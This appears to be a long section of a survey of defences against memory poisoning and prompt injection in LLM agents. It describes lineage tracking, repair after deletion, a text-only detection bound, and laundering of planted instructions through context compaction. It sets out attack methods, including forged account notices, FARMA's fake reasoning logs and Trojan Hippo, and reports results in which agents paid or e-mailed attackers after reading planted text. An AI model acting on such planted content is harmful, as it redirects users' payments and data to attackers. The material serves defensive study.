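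### Why a higher threshold gives less protection

A high threshold sounds strict, but it makes more links too weak to count, so untrusted labels disappear sooner. The *MemLineage* researchers illustrate this with a judge that becomes less confident at each rewriting. The weight of the link at step $K$ is

$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$

| Rewriting step | Weight of the link | Does the label pass at $\tau = 0.30$? | Does it pass at $\tau = 0.10$? |
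|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.30, the untrusted label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. The paper gives 0.10 as the safe threshold for five rewritings because the researchers tried only seven values, none between 0.10 and 0.30. By the formula, the label would survive all five at any threshold below 0.216.

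The researchers assumed the decline when they set the weights with the formula, so the test shows how the rule treats given weights, not how accurately a real model would estimate them. The rule compares each link's weight with the threshold separately and doesn't multiply the weights along the chain. If each rewrite stayed close to the previous version and the judge scored every link at 0.9, the label would survive any number of steps.

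When no parent has a strong link, the rule gives the new entry a label of 0, the most trusted one. The fifth version of the Norvale note would then be trusted as much as the user's own words. The paper notes this risk and suggests treating such entries as untrusted instead, though this would cause more false alarms.

That change would not cover every case, because the default applies only to entries without strong parents. In one of the paper's tests of its own weak points, an entry had strong links to trusted parents and a link with a weight of 0.20 to an untrusted parent in the same context. With the threshold at 0.30, the rule ignored the untrusted parent and the harmful action went ahead. Counting every link with a weight above zero stopped this attack.

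Links can also be missing. *MemLineage* normally treats the results of the agent's latest memory search as the parents of the next entry. In a test where the agent wrote an entry with no preceding search and no declared parents, the harmful action went ahead. A strict setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents blocked it, but also blocked a legitimate e-mail that the user had directly asked the agent to remember.

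### What the tests establish

On the scripted test from the previous section, the full *MemLineage* design reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three attack families, which shows that the rules work as intended on those fixed cases. The test used the coarse method, so it didn't depend on a judge's scores.

The researchers also tested hosted models on their two-session example with the vendor's document. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the e-mail in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither sent it with *MemLineage* in place. The samples are small, so the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex with the defence could still be as high as 16%. A third model, GPT-5.2, never sent the e-mail under any condition, so its results give no evidence about the defence.

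*MemLineage* cut successful attacks from six to none in the previous section's six AgentDojo banking cases when tested on the deliberately vulnerable agent, which accepts whatever its tools return.

AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so the test shows that the gate can block a payment when it has the right labels, but not that the labels survive repeated rewriting. The researchers supplied some of those labels themselves, using the benchmark's correct answers in place of authenticated bills. In the vulnerable setting, the agent completed two of the six original tasks when the defence only refused bad payments, the same as with no defence. Substituting values from trusted bills raised this to four.

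The design's main practical advantage is that it can judge each value separately. In 13 scripted cases, trusted and untrusted text were both in the context when the agent had to act. Under a cruder rule that refused every sensitive action in such a context, the agent completed none of the legitimate actions. *MemLineage*'s checks on individual values blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still let the agent complete nine of the legitimate actions.

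*SAFE-Mem* (2026), a paper by another team that proposes its own defence, tests *MemLineage* on MPBench, a benchmark where attacks on undefended agents succeeded 26.7% of the time with GPT-5.6 Terra and 49.8% with GPT-4o mini. With *MemLineage*, attacks on the agent's answers succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. This is consistent with its design, since the gate checks only sensitive actions. It would not protect an employee who asked the agent for Norvale's account number and then typed the answer into the bank's website.

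### Can an attacker make the links disappear?

Louck argues that lineage is the wrong basis for authority because an attacker can influence it. The model that scores the links has to read the attacker's text. If that text leads the model to give low scores, the system treats the new entry as trusted.

To reduce this danger, *MemLineage* passes the text to the judge as quoted data, tells the judge not to follow instructions in it, and cuts each parent to 2,000 bytes. The paper says that some risk remains. The cut may also create a new gap, because the judge could miss a sentence that the summary took from further down a long web page.

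In Louck's test on three models, refusing entries of uncertain lineage stopped the summary attacks but not the tool echoes. It also blocked every legitimate action that relied on such an entry. Louck concludes that changing the default for these entries cannot fix this class of defence.

The probe tested Louck's simplified stand-in for *MemLineage*, not the system itself. The stand-in allows an action unless an entry supporting that action still has a link to an untrusted source. Louck states that the stand-in had perfect links, but in the summary attack the paraphrase removes the link before the check runs.

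*MemLineage*'s rules would probably give a different result from Louck's for many summaries. If the web note was in the context when the agent wrote the summary, the coarse method links the summary to the note regardless of wording, and the gate blocks the payment. The two-session test worked this way. Louck's result would apply if the software failed to record the parent, or if a judge scored the link below the threshold.

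The tool echo is a more serious problem. If a trusted search tool returns text from a copy of the web page on the shared drive, the tool's result may be the new entry's only parent. *MemLineage* classifies audited tools as "semi-trusted" and warns that their output may contain an attacker's text, but its four numerical labels include no separate level for this. The rule would pass on a trusted label, as Louck predicts, if the developer had labelled the tool's result as trusted and the software had not recorded what the tool read.

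The policy blocked every legitimate action that relied on an uncertain entry because it refuses such entries by design. Legitimate actions with clear lineage all succeeded. The effect on a real firm would depend on how many of its entries are uncertain, which neither paper measures.

Another of Louck's tests shows the difference between the baseline and *MemLineage* more clearly. The test reproduces Trojan Hippo, a published attack that plants a dormant instruction to send out data. The baseline let through 78% of these attacks, the same share as with no defence, because the attacker's address didn't conflict with anything in a trusted register. *MemLineage*'s gate doesn't need such a conflict and, if the links were intact, could refuse to send the data because the address came from an outside source.

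### Finding everything derived from a bad entry

Lineage also helps after an attack. Suppose the furniture maker learns on 2 April that the web page was a fraud. Deleting the note of 3 March would still leave the merged line of 15 March and any later summaries that repeat the account number.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat this as a search through the graph. If $F$ is the set of withdrawn entries and $E^{\text{inf}}$ the set of links that record influence, the affected entries are

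$C(F) = \text{Reach}(F; E^{\text{inf}})$

This set contains the withdrawn entries and everything the system can reach from them by following the links forward. The system takes all of these out of use before it repairs any. It then tries to rebuild useful items from the remaining sources, and puts an item back only if it passes validation and every rebuilt item it depends on is also back in use. For example, the merged Norvale line might return with its delivery dates but without the account number.

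Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. After a deletion, correction or change of tool, the existing systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, but its design guarantees that result if the graph is complete, as the experiments assumed. It restored between 5.1% and 45.1% of the withdrawn items that looked repairable, depending on the data and the kind of change.

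The assumption of a complete graph is hard to satisfy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that a system that summarizes without keeping links has lost the path that a deletion would need to follow. The system therefore has to record the links as it summarizes, before anyone knows which entry is bad.

Recording a memory's sources may not take much code. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes an addition to mem0 of about 140 lines that logs what the model sees during each write. It records every memory mem0 retrieves as a parent of whatever mem0 then stores, along with the last ten messages if mem0 shows them to the model. The paper also found that mem0 kept a second, unencrypted database of raw messages and old versions, and that its delete operation copied the deleted text into that database.

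Recording everything in view has the same drawback as *MemLineage*'s coarse method. Erasing a source also erases entries that the model wrote while the source was in the context, even if they took nothing from it. *Forget the Lineage* calls the extent of this damage the "forgetting radius". One remedy is to rewrite the affected entries without the source, which takes one model call per affected session.

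How far removal should go depends on its purpose. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) is about a user's right to have messages forgotten, so it counts a deletion as correct only if everything the model derived from the message is deleted too. *PACMI* (2026) is about facts that change, such as a hotel selling out after the agent has planned a trip around it. It follows the links from the old fact and can mark entries as needing verification, kept for history only, or superseded. In the case of the fraudulent account number, the furniture maker would want the agent to stop using the entries but would still want an investigator to be able to read them. *MemLineage* keeps this evidence by adding a signed deletion notice to its log and retaining the original record.

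### Withdrawn entries that still come back

A deletion notice helps only if the memory search applies it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They stored an outdated policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one case, the old policy allowed a software release after one reviewer's approval, and the new one did not. The study covered nine such scenarios and nine models.

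None of the systems enforced withdrawals in every case. When the researchers supplied the policy change as plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee never marked the old policy as withdrawn. Zep marked it in six of the nine scenarios but didn't pass the mark on to the application. Graphiti made the mark visible, but its default search still returned the old policy. Mem0's search also returned the old policy when the researchers stored it with an expiry date and switched off the filter that normally hides expired entries.

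In these last two set-ups, the search ranked the withdrawn policy above its replacement in all 81 combinations of scenario and model. The search doesn't depend on which model reads the results, so this amounts to nine scenarios out of nine on each system. The agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate was 81.0% in scenarios where the agent's instructions contained no rule against the action and 12.9% where they contained one, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

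Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the overall rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. A filter that removed withdrawn entries before the agent saw them reduced the rate to zero. Mem0 has this filter on by default, and with the same data the agent took no unsafe actions there until the researchers switched the filter off. Checking an entry's origin would not have helped, because both policies came from the organization.

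Asking a second agent to review the decision didn't help either. In another test on Graphiti, a reviewing agent searched the same memory with its own question. The reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had chosen it. Filtering every agent's search reduced unsafe choices to zero in this test too.

But the filter stopped working reliably once agents began recording their own decisions. Shen and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had acted on the withdrawn policy and stored its decision as a new entry. The filter removed the old policy from later searches but kept the decision, which nobody had withdrawn. The next agent then took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and the third agent did so in 83.1%. When the decisions went through Graphiti's usual fact extraction, only 6.1% remained active entries, and those rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

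The furniture maker could face the same problem with its payment log. Suppose the agent pays the fraudulent account on 28 March and stores the line "Paid Norvale, account ending 4471". Withdrawing the web note on 2 April doesn't change that line, and in May the agent could treat the line as evidence that the account is correct. If the software had linked the payment record to the entries the agent could see when writing it, a search like MemoRepair's would find the record and withdraw it along with the note.

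## Why can a check that reads only text fail against a good imitation?

A check can trace an entry to its source only if the software recorded the links between them earlier. Without those links, the check has only the text to go on. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, from November 2026, proves a limit on how much a stronger language model can help by looking for signs of forgery. If an attacker can write a notice exactly as Norvale would, no model can tell the forged notice from a real one by reading them.

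### The text-only bound

Suppose the furniture maker receives notices of new bank accounts, some from suppliers and some from fraudsters. A check is text-only if the text itself is its only evidence of who wrote each part of its input. The check could be a keyword filter, a language model, or one model that summarizes followed by another that decides. Role labels don't distinguish genuine notices from forged ones here, because both arrive as the output of the same tool.

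Let $t$ be everything the check reads, including the notice and the surrounding conversation. $P_L$ gives the probability of each possible text when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and $P_A$ gives it when the attacker did. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$\text{TV}(P_L, P_A) = \max_S |P_L(S) - P_A(S)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t |P_L(t) - P_A(t)|$

where $S$ can be any set of texts. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

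Let $p_L$ be the probability that the check admits the account number in a legitimate notice, and $p_A$ the probability that it admits the one in a forged notice. The bound is

$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$

To prove it, let $g(t)$ be the probability that the check admits the account number after reading $t$. For a fixed rule this is always 0 or 1, and for a language model it can be anything in between. In both cases it depends only on $t$, so

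$p_L - p_A = \sum_t g(t)\,(P_L(t) - P_A(t))$

The sum is largest when $g(t)$ is 1 for every text that is more probable under $P_L$ and 0 for all others. It then equals the total variation distance, so no check can do better. A check that used this rule would reach the bound, but building it would require knowing both distributions.

For example, suppose 90% of genuine notices use a certain layout, F, but only 60% of forged ones do, and the notices don't differ in any other way. The distance is 0.3, so the best possible gap is 30 percentage points.

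| Check | Genuine notices admitted | Forged notices admitted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Admit only layout F | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Admit layout F one time in six, at random | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A firm that wanted to admit no more than 10% of the forged notices could therefore admit at most 15% of the genuine ones. If the attacker uses layout F 90% of the time too, the distance falls to zero. Every check, whether a one-line rule or the best language model, then admits forged notices as often as genuine ones.

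To reach zero, a forged notice must copy the layout of genuine notices and use account numbers that look like theirs, and the rest of its text must not depend on who wrote it. If Norvale would normally discuss a change of bank by e-mail first, and the check can read those e-mails, a forged notice with no earlier discussion is easier to detect.

The bound limits only the difference between the two rates. A firm can still stop every forgery by refusing all account changes that arrive in a notice, but it would refuse the genuine ones too.

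### Policies derived from summaries

The paper that gives the proof tests the problem on Progent, a published defence that restricts what an agent may do. Before the agent uses any tools, a language model reads the user's latest message and writes a policy, which is a list of permitted actions and the values they may contain. Progent normally writes one policy per session. The researchers had it write a new one for each request, because an agent with a frozen policy completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy.

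After compaction, the latest user message may not come from the user. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and in every one the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. The Codex compactions came from 51 sessions with an unusually low limit of 15,000 tokens, and they cover only the case where Codex compacts locally. The count is therefore reliable evidence of where these versions put the summary, but not of how often compaction happens in normal use.

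In one of the study's examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the new policy permits that payment. When the older GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, such attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after compaction, about as often as with no defence (33 of 100).

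Newer models handled planted instructions much better. When GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote summaries using the compaction prompts from Claude Code and Codex, 220 summaries kept the attacker's account or address, and the models flagged it in 219 of those with a word such as "malicious" or "untrusted". But when the attacker stated an account number as plain information, with no instruction, the models flagged it in only 11 of the 86 banking summaries that kept it. Unlike a command to the agent, an account number is normal in a bank record.

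These flags affect the policy. Across the products' own compaction prompts, the policy named the attacker's account or address for 7 of 230 flagged summaries and 349 of 536 unflagged ones. Flagged summaries may differ in other ways, so the researchers added one warning sentence to 150 summaries and changed nothing else. The share of policies naming the attacker fell from 61% to 39%. A warning therefore helps, but less than the first comparison suggests.

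Leaving the account out of the summary doesn't fully solve the problem either. When summaries omitted the attacker's account or address, none of the 918 resulting policies named it. But 78 of the 410 banking policies among them would still have allowed the attacker's transfer, often because they left the recipient open. When the agent ran under policies with this gap, it read the planted text again and completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs.

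In the clearest test, the user gives the agent the landlord's correct account number and then asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, and it states a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

| Text used to write the policy | Policies by GPT-4o that admit the attacker's account | Policies by GPT-5.5 that admit the attacker's account |
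|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| The user's own messages | None | None |

Admitting the account doesn't guarantee a payment. A GPT-5.4-mini agent completed the transfer in 33 of 80 runs under the policies derived from summaries.

The study doesn't measure the total variation distance, because it included only attackers' notices and no matching genuine ones. Its results fit the bound, since the models mostly caught text that no legitimate source would write and missed text that a legitimate source might write. The zeros in the table don't contradict the bound, because a policy that permits payment only to the account the user gave would also refuse a new account from the real landlord.

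### How this fits with the earlier result on Codex

Dabirsiaghi and the compaction study examined different steps, so their findings about Codex don't conflict. Dabirsiaghi looked at how the summary describes the planted line, and found that Codex never attributed a forged approval to the user in 15 runs. Codex often kept the line but presented it as the content of a document. The compaction study looked at where the software then puts the finished summary, and found that Codex puts it in the user's position.

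In live sessions with Claude Code, summaries correctly attributed an account number to a notice, but the software still passed the whole summary to Progent as the user's latest message. When the attacker's notice contained only a field with the rent account, every summary that kept the number described it as the notice's rent account. The resulting policy still allowed the agent to redirect the rent to that account in 4 of 5 sessions. By Dabirsiaghi's measure, summaries like these would not count as laundered.

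The harm also depends on how the next check treats the summary. Codex's own reviewer, Guardian, compares each action that has side effects with what the user authorized. The researchers edited saved Codex summaries to include a claim that the user wanted the next payment to go to the attacker. Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian to attribute summaries to the assistant, and the new version approved none of the 33. With unedited summaries, each version approved 2 of 33 payments when the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, and none of 18 when the user had not.

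### Two other impossibility claims

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) claims to prove that no deterministic filter can guarantee safety if it reads only a memory entry and the current question when deciding whether to show the entry to the agent. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write fluent text that the memory search will score as relevant. The attacker adds a false claim to a long entry on the right subject. Because the claim is a small part of the entry, it barely changes the entry's relevance score, and the entry passes any relevance threshold.

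But a filter can use rules other than relevance. A filter that admits nothing, or only sentences from a fixed list of safe ones, meets the theorem's definition and never admits a harmful entry. The theorem therefore needs another premise, that the filter must admit some relevant text that an attacker could use. This is reasonable for a useful memory. If the furniture maker wants the filter to admit "Norvale's new account ends in 4471" when Norvale sent it, a deterministic filter that reads only the content must also admit that sentence from a fraudster. With this premise, the theorem's conclusion holds. It is the simplest case of the text-only bound, in which the genuine and forged texts are identical.

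Sharma presents a test of a simple filter as confirmation of the theorem. The filter looked for suspicious keywords, unusual statistics and text unlike the rest of the memory. Attacks written as ordinary company policy got past it in all 15 scenarios, but it also stopped only one of the 14 simple attacks that succeeded without a defence. The test shows that this filter was weak, but it can't confirm a claim about every possible filter.

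The theorem doesn't cover one part of Sharma's defence, which makes random choices and doesn't judge content. It retrieves 20 entries, has the agent answer five times from random samples of five, and takes the majority verdict. If the attacker has planted one of the 20 entries, it appears in three or more samples only 10.4% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The text-only bound covers random choices, so it applies here. A single genuine correction to Norvale's account number would appear in three or more samples just as rarely. The protection depends on the assumption that the attacker can plant very few entries. With three planted entries, the guaranteed limit on attack success rises to 68.4%.

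Louck takes a different approach with a theorem labelled T1. It concerns a gate that gives each entry one of three levels of authority: untrusted, agent or trusted. Louck calls a gate $D$ malleable if an attacker can raise an entry's level without anyone trustworthy approving it, for example by having the agent summarize the entry. Formally, there is an entry $x$ and a sequence of laundering steps $\tau$ with

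$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$

According to T1, any gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a lineage link that can be derived from that content, is malleable and allows a forbidden action. Louck checked this with a program that explores every reachable state of a model memory with three slots and at most two sessions. The program found a violation in three steps: the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.

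The model's small size matters little for this result, because an attack that works in a small memory should also work in a larger one. The assumption about paraphrasing matters more. In the model, a paraphrase can change both the content and the link, so a gate that reads only those two cannot recognize the original source. Real summaries, however, may leave clues to the source in the text. The assumption also doesn't apply to *MemLineage*'s coarse method, because its links don't depend on the wording.

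Read literally, T1 has the same gap as Sharma's theorem. A gate that labels every entry untrusted isn't malleable, since no paraphrase can raise the level. Louck's own experiment with a language model as judge includes this extreme. At the strictest threshold, the judge stopped all 81 laundered attacks and all 27 legitimate actions. At a looser one, it allowed every legitimate action, and 25.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 55.6% at the loosest setting. Louck concludes that no threshold separates laundered entries from legitimate ones. None did so perfectly, but the judge roughly halved the attacks' success rate without blocking any legitimate action, so the laundered entries were not perfect imitations.

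| | Text-only bound | Sharma's theorem | Louck's T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check reads | Any text, with no other evidence of who wrote it | An entry's content and the current question | An entry's content, or a link that can be derived from it |
| Does the result cover random choices? | Yes | No | No, the gate follows a fixed rule |
| What the attacker needs | Text that resembles genuine records | Fluent, relevant text with a false claim | A rewriting that makes the entry look harmless |
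| Conclusion | The gap can't exceed the distance between the texts | Some harmful entry gets through | Some sequence of steps leads to a forbidden action |
| Is a check that refuses everything a counterexample? | No, because its gap is zero | Yes, as stated | Yes, as stated |

The text-only bound is the most useful of the three for judging a real check because it allows for partial success. The other two show that a failure exists under their premises, but not how often it would happen.

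### Imperfect imitations and outside evidence

Attackers rarely know exactly what genuine records look like, so text checks can catch some forgeries. The total variation distance is hard to measure directly, because it depends on the best possible check. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) instead estimates how well a fixed set of detectors separates attacked entries from harmless ones. The set includes detectors for injected instructions, untypical wording and internal contradictions. The method takes the observed separation and adds a margin for sampling error:

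$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4k/\delta)}{2n_A}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4k/\delta)}{2n_B}}$

Here $k$ is the number of detectors, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of attacked and harmless entries. With three detectors and a 5% chance of error, the margin is about 33 percentage points for 100 entries of each kind and about 10 points for 1,000. If the result is low, these detectors are nearly useless against the attack, but a better detector might exist.

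An attacker can also learn from a detector's verdicts. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tests planted notes that falsely claim the agent has already carried out a safety step. The researchers gave a language model the list of signals a text filter looks for and had it rewrite the notes until ten passed the filter and convinced the agent. On a Llama model, these notes succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 44% for notes the researchers reworded by hand. On every model, notes reworded to avoid the filter succeeded about as often against it as with no defence. The automated attacker kept only notes that worked, so the 62% applies to a persistent attacker rather than a typical forgery.

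The researchers' own defence checks whether the software carried out the claimed step. It blocked every note from the automated attacker, and none of the notes that the researchers reworded by hand succeeded against it. For the reworded notes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 1.3%. The text-only bound doesn't apply to this defence, because the check uses a record of events that the attacker's wording can't change. If the payments agent had a note saying that somebody had already confirmed Norvale's account by telephone, the firm could look for the call in its telephone log.

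But outside evidence must concern the value in question. The compaction study's remedy, a gate that shows Progent only the user's authenticated messages, protects an account number that the user has stated. If the user relies on a notice for the number, the gate can't distinguish a genuine notice from a forged one. When the user asked the agent to pay the rent as the notice instructed, GPT-5.5's policies based on summaries allowed the attacker's account in 306 of 320 cases. Policies based only on the user's messages allowed it in 4 of 40 cases for each of the two wordings of the notice.

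The researchers prove that the text-only bound still applies here, because the authenticated messages are the same whoever wrote the notice. An employee who tells the agent to use the account in Norvale's latest notice has authorized a payment, but hasn't established that Norvale wrote the notice. Norvale's signature on the notice could establish that, and so could a call to a telephone number the firm already had on file.

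## How well do detectors find forged and laundered entries?

Detectors can catch imperfect imitations, but no text-only check can recognize a perfect one. A detector's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate entries or actions that it wrongly flags.

### Asking a language model to judge each entry

The judge in Louck's experiment scores each entry from 0 to 100 for how malicious it seems, and the software blocks any entry that scores at or above a threshold. The table shows how the choice of threshold affected the 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

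| Threshold | Legitimate actions allowed, of 27 | Attacks that succeeded, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | All | 21 |
| 100 | All | 45 |

No threshold stopped every attack without blocking some legitimate actions. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 stopped 12 more attacks but also blocked 14 more legitimate actions. A firm that had to avoid blocking real payments would choose 75, and 25.9% of the attacks would succeed. The judge allowed all 27 legitimate actions at that setting, but its true error rate is uncertain, because a judge that wrongly blocked one legitimate action in ten would still have about a 6% chance of the same result.

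In a larger test with eight models and no laundering, the judge helped less when the attacker wrote more carefully. It cut the success rate of blatant attacks from 43.8% to 6.5%, and of disguised attacks from 27.6% to 12.2%. When the planted text also included made-up confirmations from trusted sources, the rate fell only from 22.2% to 12.9%.

The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-5-chat flagged nothing as the judge, so attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 81%. A firm would therefore have to retest its judge whenever it changed models.

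### Five signals of forged reasoning

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes FARMA, an attack on the agent's record of its own reasoning. An attacker who can write to the memory store, for instance through a compromised plugin, plants false entries recording that the agent has already carried out a safety check. The attacker falsely labels each entry with the source "agent" and the trust level "verified". After the first three entries, the attacker adds ten more that cite more and more earlier runs as precedent. In the supplier case, the entries might record that the agent had verified Norvale's new account and paid into it a dozen times without problems.

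The paper also proposes a defence, SENTINEL, which has five layers. The first four look for forbidden keywords, suspicious patterns and untrusted source labels. Removing any one of them made no difference in the main test, but without the fifth, the Reasoning Guard, the attack succeeded every time. The guard computes five signals:

| Signal | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Provenance anomaly | An entry reads like the agent's own log, but its label gives an external or unknown source |
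| Self-reference mismatch | The entry cites more earlier runs than the store contains |
| Suspicious phrases | The entry contains at least three stock phrases such as "established pattern" |
| Implausible claim | The entry claims a perfect record over a large number of runs |
| Structure | The entry opens in a way typical of the forgeries, such as "Decision log update" |

The guard adds the signals into a score:

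$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i$

Each signal $s_i$ is at most 1 and each weight $w_i$ is 0.2. The guard rejects an entry if $F$ exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three signals to fire. FARMA's entries name the agent as their source, which keeps the provenance signal at zero. If an attacker also avoids triggering any two of the other four signals, the entry scores at most 0.4 and the guard accepts it.

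The table shows how often the attack succeeded against SENTINEL and against A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that rejects entries that disagree with the majority.

| Agent and model | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 100% on each | 100% on each | 0% on each |
| Question answering: GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping: GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 38% | 0% |

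A-MemGuard did badly because FARMA's repeated entries had become the majority. The paper reports 50 trials per result, although the confidence interval for SENTINEL on the shopping agent matches 30 trials. SENTINEL also rejected none of 326 genuine reasoning entries, 300 of which came from the same three kinds of agent running with clean memories.

These results show that the guard recognizes FARMA's original wording. The researchers built its list of stock phrases by analysing FARMA's templates, and the guard gave no significant protection when they paraphrased the attack in a preliminary test. The text filter that failed against reworded notes in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* was a reproduction of this guard, so a second team has confirmed the weakness.

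The second team also found more false alarms. They tested genuine log entries in three styles, and their version of the guard rejected the style that resembled an audit log, blocking 33% of legitimate operations. The rate at a particular firm depends on how many of its agent's entries resemble an audit log, as a payments agent's probably would, so neither 0% nor 33% predicts it.

### Looking for entries that don't fit

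A detector can also compare a new entry with the agent's ordinary notes, without a list of suspicious phrases. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tests one that measures how many words an entry shares with earlier notes about other subjects. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294. With the threshold set to keep the genuine notes, the detector flagged only 6 of 24 versions of the attack. The researchers acknowledge that a detector that compares meanings instead of words might do better.

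Checking entries one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on ten families of models, using 1,227 cases checked by hand. Defences that act when the agent writes an entry, such as checks for consistency with existing records, stopped many attacks that relied on a single false record. They did not reliably stop attacks in which several records are harmful only together, or in which a record stays harmless until a particular request activates it. For example, one note might give a certain online directory as the source for supplier accounts, and another might record that the directory has an entry for Norvale. Neither note contains a false account number, but together they could send the agent to the attacker's page.

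### Comparing a summary with the original messages

Some detectors use evidence beyond the entry itself. Dabirsiaghi's check on a coding agent's summaries compares each claim that a summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages, which the software still holds. If no message supports the claim, the software keeps it but relabels it as unattributed.

The first version required the claim to appear word for word in a user message. It caught nearly all the laundering but also demoted 72 to 100% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase and combine what users write. For example, if an employee writes "don't pay Norvale until I've seen the invoice" and the summary reads "User wants to review Norvale's invoice before payment", the claim is accurate but doesn't match the employee's wording.

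The second version, called provenance contrast, compares the claim with both the user's messages and the untrusted text, and demotes the claim if it matches the untrusted text more closely. Lower settings make the check stricter.

| Setting | Legitimate claims demoted | Laundering caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 56% |

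Dabirsiaghi recommends 0.15. On the same data, a warning in the summarizer's prompt stopped only about 13% of the laundering on Anthropic's model and 25% on OpenAI's. The advantage over the warning is clear, but the 2% is less certain because the 324 legitimate claims came from only four sessions.

No attacker has yet tried to evade this check, and Dabirsiaghi expects that text imitating the user's wording would get past it. If the employee had written "pay Norvale's March invoice", a web page could contain "pay Norvale's March invoice to the account ending 4471". Most of that sentence would match the employee's message, but the account number would not, so a check for payments would need to compare the number separately.

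### Ranking search results by origin

A system can also leave suspicious entries in memory but make them harder to retrieve. *Utility Under Attack* tests this approach in Aegis, a memory product made by the author's company. The test uses LongMemEval, a public set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short passages of conversation that stated a false answer in wording similar to the question's. The passages contained no instructions, and no one adjusted them to suit the search method.

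These 360 passages made up 1.2% of the stored memories, but they reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's content filter, which caught 83.2% of planted instructions in a separate test, rejected none of these passages.

The remaining defence was the search ranking, which gives trusted memories a higher score. Leaving out smaller terms for matters such as age, the score is

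$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q,m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m)$

where $\text{sim}(q,m)$ is the similarity between the question $q$ and the memory $m$, and $\tau(m)$ is the trust value. Untrusted outside content has a trust value of 0, and the user's own conversations have 0.7. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

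$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$

With the product's default weights, $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$, this margin is 0.175. The planted passages were 0.32 closer to the question than the genuine evidence, so they still ranked higher. Accuracy was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the 30.0% without the trust term.

Changing the weights to $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$ raises the margin to 0.544. The results then depended on which genuine memories were also untrusted:

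| Memories with the untrusted label | Accuracy without the trust term | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| The planted passages | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The planted passages and about a fifth of the irrelevant history | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The passages that contain the correct answer, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The higher weight worked by removing untrusted content almost completely. This helped when that content was false or irrelevant, and part of the gain to 70.0% probably came from removing irrelevant text along with the planted passages. But when the correct answer was in untrusted content, the search didn't return it for any of the 120 questions. The model then usually declined to answer instead of inventing something, which is at least safer.

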